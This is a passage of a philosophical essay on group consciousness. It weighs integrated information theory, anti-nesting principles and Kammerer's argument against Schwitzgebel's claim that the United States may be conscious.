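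Calculating Φ for a country would require a complete diagram of what affects what, and the calculation is probably intractable for large systems. List therefore gives three general reasons to expect Φ to be low. Kramer disputes each of them in *What it might be like to be a group agent*.

List's first reason is that the units of a large organisation are fairly self-contained and depend more on their own members than on other units. Kramer answers that this varies from group to group. A company's publicity staff can ignore the personnel office, but soldiers in a platoon constantly tell one another where the enemy is and what supplies remain. Brains also have fairly self-contained parts, such as circuits that detect lines on their own before other circuits combine the results. The point about brains is fair, but a country looks more like the company than the platoon.

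List's second reason is that if a random process replaced some of a group's central decision-makers, such as members of a board of directors, the others would still function in a fairly orderly way. Kramer counters with the example of a pair of tennis players. If one of them moved at random, the other would have to cover the whole court. I think Kramer has the stronger argument. Φ depends on how much the remaining members' states vary with those of the random ones, and the states of directors who work around an erratic colleague may vary a good deal even if they still run the company well.

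List's third reason, which is close to Chalmers's suggestion, is that individuals do most of a group's information processing in their own heads. Kramer replies with the examples of couples who rely on each other to remember different things, and brainstorming sessions in which the useful ideas come from combining what several people say. These are real cases of information processing between people, but they don't show that most groups work this way.

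List concludes that a group's Φ isn't remotely close to that of a rat or a mouse, but this doesn't follow even if he is right about the proportions. What passes between people may be small compared with what happens inside human brains and still be large compared with what happens inside a mouse's brain. Neither List nor Kramer gives a figure for any group or animal, so List's three reasons make a low Φ plausible but don't establish it.

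Kramer proposes that group consciousness would come and go with the group's tasks. A company might have no experiences outside working hours, and a platoon might see and hear as a group without a sense of touch. This depends on counting only the information relevant to a task, whereas Φ as List defines it covers every change in the parts. Kramer's best examples are small groups that coordinate closely, so they give little support to the idea that the United States is conscious.

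List's argument requires only that a high Φ be necessary for rich experience, so it still works if other things are necessary too. He also allows that some science-fiction groups could have a much higher Φ than real ones. A reader can therefore agree with him about nations and still accept that supersquids and antheads are conscious.

### Can a group believe anything without consciousness?

On List's view, a country can have beliefs while having almost no experiences, or none. Overgaard and Salice (2019), in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, argue that a group with no consciousness at all cannot have beliefs. They say that to believe something is to take it to be true, and that nobody takes a claim to be true unless they are disposed to consciously judge it true, at least when awake, thinking clearly and considering the question.

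A person can act as if a claim were true without believing it. Overgaard and Salice borrow the example of a military commander who has no reliable information about the enemy but gives orders on the assumption that they have taken a nearby hill. He may behave exactly like someone who believes this, but he has no settled view. Information can also guide behaviour without being a belief. English speakers seem to have information about grammar in their heads that lets them spot a bad sentence, yet many wouldn't recognise the underlying rule as true if someone stated it.

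A defender of group beliefs could say that they are a different kind of belief with different requirements. Overgaard and Salice reply that if guiding behaviour in the right way makes a group's state a belief, it should also make a person's hidden grammatical information a belief. A group's members can make conscious judgements, but this doesn't help the defender, because whoever has the belief must be able to make the judgement. List could answer that groups are aware of things in a functional sense, since information is available for them to use and report. Overgaard and Salice doubt that anything could have this kind of awareness without experiences.

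Overgaard and Salice's argument is conditional, so it doesn't show that the United States lacks consciousness. Someone sure that the country has beliefs could even use it to conclude that the country is conscious. But by their standard, invading Iraq or moving an army around a mountain can't establish that the country believes anything, just as the commander's orders can't establish that he does. Schwitzgebel can describe the same events more cautiously, as a system storing information and acting on it. His argument needs only that, and Overgaard and Salice don't object to states that merely resemble beliefs. But a critic could then ask why information that guides a country's behaviour should involve experience when the grammatical information in a person's head apparently doesn't.

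## Can a conscious being have conscious parts?

A materialist can consistently hold that supersquids are conscious but antheads and the United States are not, on the grounds that a conscious being can't consist of other conscious beings. A supersquid's limbs think and act only as parts of the animal, so we don't have to suppose that they have minds of their own. But the insects inside an anthead may well have experiences, and American citizens certainly do.

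Schwitzgebel calls a rule against conscious wholes with conscious parts an anti-nesting principle. Some versions forbid them in all cases, others only under stated conditions. If an unrestricted version is true, a country could match a rabbit in intelligence, self-monitoring and flow of information and still have no experiences, because its people have them. A reader of the blog post *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015) pointed out that such a rule would equally allow a conscious nation with unconscious citizens. Schwitzgebel replied that we know individual people are conscious, so under such a rule the nation must be the one that isn't.

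### Bees, brains and ballots

The philosopher Hilary Putnam helped popularize functionalism in the 1960s, but he added one exception. He stipulated that no organism that can feel pain divides into parts that can each feel pain separately. According to Schwitzgebel, Putnam's only reason was to rule out "swarms of bees as single pain-feelers". Putnam didn't explain why a swarm couldn't feel pain, or why bees could never evolve into a swarm that did.

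Ned Block answered Putnam by imagining tiny conscious organisms that enter a person's brain. Each takes over the job of a single neuron, or part of one, and does it perfectly. The person goes on talking, thinking and complaining of headaches as before. But if the organisms can feel pain, Putnam's rule implies that the person no longer can. This is especially awkward for a functionalist, because the brain's functional organisation hasn't changed.

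Giulio Tononi added a similar rule, the exclusion postulate, to integrated information theory in 2012. Under this rule, when one integrated system contains another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious. Schwitzgebel reports that Tononi appealed to Occam's razor, the advice not to assume more things than necessary, and to the seeming absurdity of two people in conversation producing a further mind. Schwitzgebel replies that Tononi can't rely on intuition here, since his theory attributes a little consciousness even to a photodiode. He also finds it unclear what counts as unnecessary when one thing contains another. For example, it is unclear whether a hydrogen atom is unnecessary once we have accepted its proton and electron.

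The theory's current version has a different defence of exclusion. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from the claim that every experience is definite. A person in bed experiences the whole scene in front of her, not just its left half, and doesn't experience the wall behind her head. They infer that a definite set of physical units must underlie each experience. To find the set, they apply a "principle of maximal existence", by which what exists is what exists the most.

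They measure this with φ<sub>s</sub> ("small phi"), which reflects how strongly a system resists division into independent parts. List's simplified Φ measures something similar, but version 4.0 uses Φ for the quantity of consciousness in a system already selected for having the highest φ<sub>s</sub> among those it overlaps with. In one worked example, a network of three units has a φ<sub>s</sub> of 0.13, two of its units together have 0.17, and one of those two alone has 0.06. The pair has the highest value, so neither the trio nor the single unit is conscious.

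Later papers keep the rule. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) repeats that a conscious system must have a higher φ<sub>s</sub> than any system that overlaps with it, and *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) still uses φ<sub>s</sub> to choose between candidates.

Exclusion strengthens List's case against conscious nations, because his comparison with mice is no longer needed. Under exclusion, a nation has no experiences if even one citizen's brain has a higher φ<sub>s</sub> than the nation does. This seems likely, because weak links between a system's parts keep its φ<sub>s</sub> low.

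But the definiteness of experience doesn't establish exclusion. A citizen and the nation could each have a separate experience with definite limits. The principle of maximal existence rules this out, but Albantakis and colleagues offer that principle as a good explanation, not as something introspection reveals.

Schwitzgebel also argues that exclusion has bizarre consequences. He imagines an enormous election with many ballot measures, organised so that the electorate integrates more and more information. If exclusion is true, all the voters lose consciousness once the electorate integrates more information than a human brain does. There must be an exact point at which this happens, so a single mail-in ballot could cause it. The voters' brains would work just as before, and the voters would go on describing their experiences.

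Under the rule in *System Integrated Information* (2022), two overlapping systems that tie for the highest φ<sub>s</sub> exclude each other. An electorate that tied with a voter's brain would therefore stop that brain from being conscious without becoming conscious itself. Schwitzgebel suggests in the comments on his 2015 post that anti-nesting principles might also let people learn surprising things by introspection. A voter who noticed that she was conscious could infer that the electorate's φ<sub>s</sub> did not yet exceed her brain's.

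Supporters of integrated information theory can accept these results, because they don't take behaviour as the test of consciousness. Accepting them is harder for materialists who judge from behaviour that rabbits and antheads are conscious.

### Dretske's objection

Fred Dretske, who explained consciousness in terms of a system's representations, had a different objection to the conscious nation. He told Schwitzgebel that the country's representations depend on the conscious states of others, which makes them conventional rather than natural. A column of mercury doesn't become conscious when people treat it as a thermometer. In 1995 Dretske had required only that natural representations not derive from a thing's designers, builders and users. Schwitzgebel reports that Dretske broadened this to "others" after they corresponded about group consciousness.

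Schwitzgebel agrees that a thing can't be conscious if all its representations depend on outsiders in this way. But citizens are parts of the United States, not outside users of it. He thinks representations should count as natural if they arise within a system and belong to the whole, as he thinks an anthead's opinions about Shakespeare and official American policy on North Korea both do. He adds that Dretske's broader rule has Block's problem, since it implies that a person could lose consciousness by inhaling tiny people who then did some of her brain's work.

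The distinction between parts and users is a good one, but the anthead is a poor analogy for the United States here. The anthead's opinion about Shakespeare can't come from an insect's opinion, because no insect has one, whereas American policy on North Korea comes from officials who think about North Korea and about what the United States should do. A critic could accept that parts aren't users and still think this difference matters.

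### Kammerer's narrower principle

François Kammerer, then a graduate student in Paris, made much of this difference in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious* (2015). He proposed a principle that a materialist could add to almost any theory of consciousness. Suppose a whole has the organisation that would normally give it some conscious state. On Kammerer's principle, it lacks that state if one of its parts plays a role that meets both of these conditions:

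- **A.** The part can play the role only by having conscious mental states about the whole, such as thoughts about what it is, what it does or what it should do.
- **B.** If no part played a role of this kind, the whole would lose the organisation that normally gives it the conscious state.

The principle is roughly that something isn't conscious if it seems conscious only because beings inside it are consciously thinking about it. Schwitzgebel sees the appeal of this principle and compares such cases to a car and its driver. The car swerves around a child because the driver is paying attention, and nobody supposes that the car and driver together have a mind in addition to the driver's.

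The anthead passes Kammerer's test because its insects have no conscious thoughts about the whole creature, and neurons could do their work. Block's tiny organisms may know whose brain they are in, and may even have chosen to help. But neurons could do their work too, so condition B fails and the person still counts as conscious.

Kammerer argues that the United States meets both conditions. Citizens think about what their country is and should do. If neurons or simple computers replaced them, or if they had no idea that they formed a group, the country could no longer do the complex things Schwitzgebel's argument relies on. This is convincing for wars and embargoes, but less so for market prices, which people can produce without thinking about the nation. The principle rules out particular conscious states, not consciousness in general, so it would not rule out any states that rested on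 that sort of activity.

Kammerer also allows that groups could be conscious. On this view, people might already belong to a conscious group without knowing it, and they could discover this without ending the group's experiences, so long as its organisation didn't come to depend on the discovery.

### Antheads with clever insects

Schwitzgebel suggests that an anthead's insects could have human-level intelligence without affecting his argument, as long as the anthead's behaviour still emerged in roughly the same way. On Kammerer's principle, whether such an anthead could be conscious depends on what the insects do with their intelligence.

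Suppose that each insect is as clever as a person but still just responds to its neighbours' nerve impulses, while privately thinking about its own affairs. Neurons could still do the insects' work, so the anthead is conscious. Now suppose that the insects hold meetings. They debate whether the anthead should praise *Hamlet*, vote, and move its mouth to give the answer they chose. The anthead would have nothing to say about the play if the insects didn't think about the anthead. It therefore has no conscious thoughts about *Hamlet*, although it might still see and hear if the insects handled sight and hearing in the old way.

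Kammerer accepts a similar result. He imagines clever organisms in a person's brain that make her talk about a theorem too complex for any human to understand. If they alter her brain once and she can then discuss the theorem without their help, she has conscious thoughts about it, just as she might after surgery. If they have to keep intervening, she hears herself talk about the theorem but has no conscious thoughts about it.

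That seems right for the theorem, since she doesn't understand what she is saying. It is harder to accept for the antheads. An anthead whose insects hold meetings could behave exactly like one whose insects don't, and neither could tell from its own conversation which kind it was. Still, the United States works much more like the anthead with meetings, so a materialist who adopts Kammerer's principle can accept that the antheads are conscious as Schwitzgebel first described them and still deny that the country is.

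### Schwitzgebel's reply

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, wrote that he hadn't seen a better defence of an anti-nesting principle, but he raised three concerns. One is that other groups, real or easily arranged, may still be conscious, and he used the United States only as an example. He also doubts that citizens think about the United States in his sense, which may include their computers and the air between them but not their unharvested crops.

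The doubt about meaning is the weaker part of this, because people can think about a country without agreeing on its exact boundaries. In the 2015 comments, Kammerer doubted that a very different entity, one its members weren't thinking about, could act so coherently. He was less troubled by the other groups. He considered group consciousness a real possibility, though he didn't think it existed, and he suggested that a full theory might need several anti-nesting principles.

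Another concern is that a group's experiences would depend on details inside its members. Schwitzgebel imagines Leo, who manages video feeds from an ocean trench, which helps a conscious group see it. On Monday he has never heard of the group. On Tuesday he learns about it and carries on as usual. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he doesn't want the group to lose its view. His work then seems to require a conscious thought about the group, so the group stops seeing the trench. On Thursday he feels better and the group can see it again, though nothing about the group's own processing has changed all week.

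Kammerer had already answered an earlier version of this story in the comments. He argued that if someone can do a job without thinking about the group, the job doesn't require such thoughts, even if a particular worker needs them to keep going on a bad day. He added that what the group sees also depends on the equipment and on the existence of Leo's position, and that some members probably had to think about the group to arrange these. Leo's mood therefore doesn't affect whether the group consciously sees the trench. It never does if those members had to think about the group, and it does all week if they didn't.

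Schwitzgebel replies that if "required" is read too strictly, nothing will meet condition A. In his February draft, he argued that any task breaks down into simple steps, none of which needs consciousness. In the April manuscript, he argues that Kammerer's principle undermines itself. Imagine that each American is replaced by a duplicate that behaves identically but is run by tiny people inside it. By Kammerer's principle, the duplicates may be unconscious. Yet they would do everything that citizens do, so the citizens' roles don't require consciousness.

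Kammerer could answer that the tiny people are parts of the country too. To run a duplicate senator during a debate about war, they would presumably have to think about the United States, and the principle would then apply to them. So the duplicates don't show that condition A can't be met. But Schwitzgebel is right that some strange cases remain. If the insects in an anthead gradually replaced their meetings with reflexes, the anthead's conscious thoughts about *Hamlet* would have to appear at some stage, even if its behaviour never changed.

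Schwitzgebel's remaining concern is that the principle is ad hoc, attractive mainly for the conclusion it leads to. Kammerer defends it as an application of Occam's razor. We shouldn't attribute consciousness to something if the mental states of others already explain its behaviour, which is why nobody attributes experiences to a puppet.

Schwitzgebel objects that cells could in principle explain everything a person does, so a general rule of this kind would also count against human consciousness. He sees no reason to adopt a narrower rule that covers only explanations citing other minds. He adds that the group explanation is often simpler. For example, an army landed at a certain beach because the beach offered the clearest path to the capital, and an account of every soldier's motives would be far more complicated.

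There is a reason to treat minds differently from cells, since a puppeteer's intentions explain away a puppet's apparent intelligence in a way that cells don't explain away a person's. But the razor gives Kammerer less support than he needs. On the theories he starts from, the right organisation is normally enough for consciousness. If a country has that organisation, its experiences aren't an extra assumption, and he has to explain why the country is an exception. In the 2015 comments, he conceded that his answer to this concern was "probably not as convincing as one could wish".

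Kammerer also claims that his principle is intuitive. A reader called Andrew reported an informal test of this. He had discussed strange minds with about 25 undergraduates in a philosophy club. Most of them rejected the idea of conscious corporations and the like, but nobody gave nesting as the reason, and they were unmoved when he suggested it.

In the book, Schwitzgebel adds a dilemma about what it means for a part to represent the whole. If tracking the anthead's position is enough, some of its insects may well do that, and the anthead might not be conscious. If a part must think of the whole as a concrete thing with its own experiences, many Americans don't think of their country that way. However, condition A requires conscious states, and an insect could track position without any. Even if it did so consciously, a neuron could probably do the same job, so condition B would fail. Kammerer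 also doesn't require Americans to think of their country as a thing with experiences, only to have thoughts about what it is, does or should do.

Schwitzgebel's other question in the book, why a part's thoughts about the whole should make the whole lose consciousness, is harder to answer. Kammerer says that every theory of consciousness leaves some question of this kind open. That is true, but a functionalist who adopts his principle has one more such question to answer than one who doesn't.

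Kammerer's argument works better as a point about evidence. When a country acts because its officials are thinking about what it should do, their minds explain much of its apparent intelligence. Its behaviour is therefore weaker evidence that it has a mind of its own than the same behaviour would be in a rabbit or an ordinary anthead. This gives a materialist a reason to doubt that the United States is conscious, but it doesn't show that it isn't.
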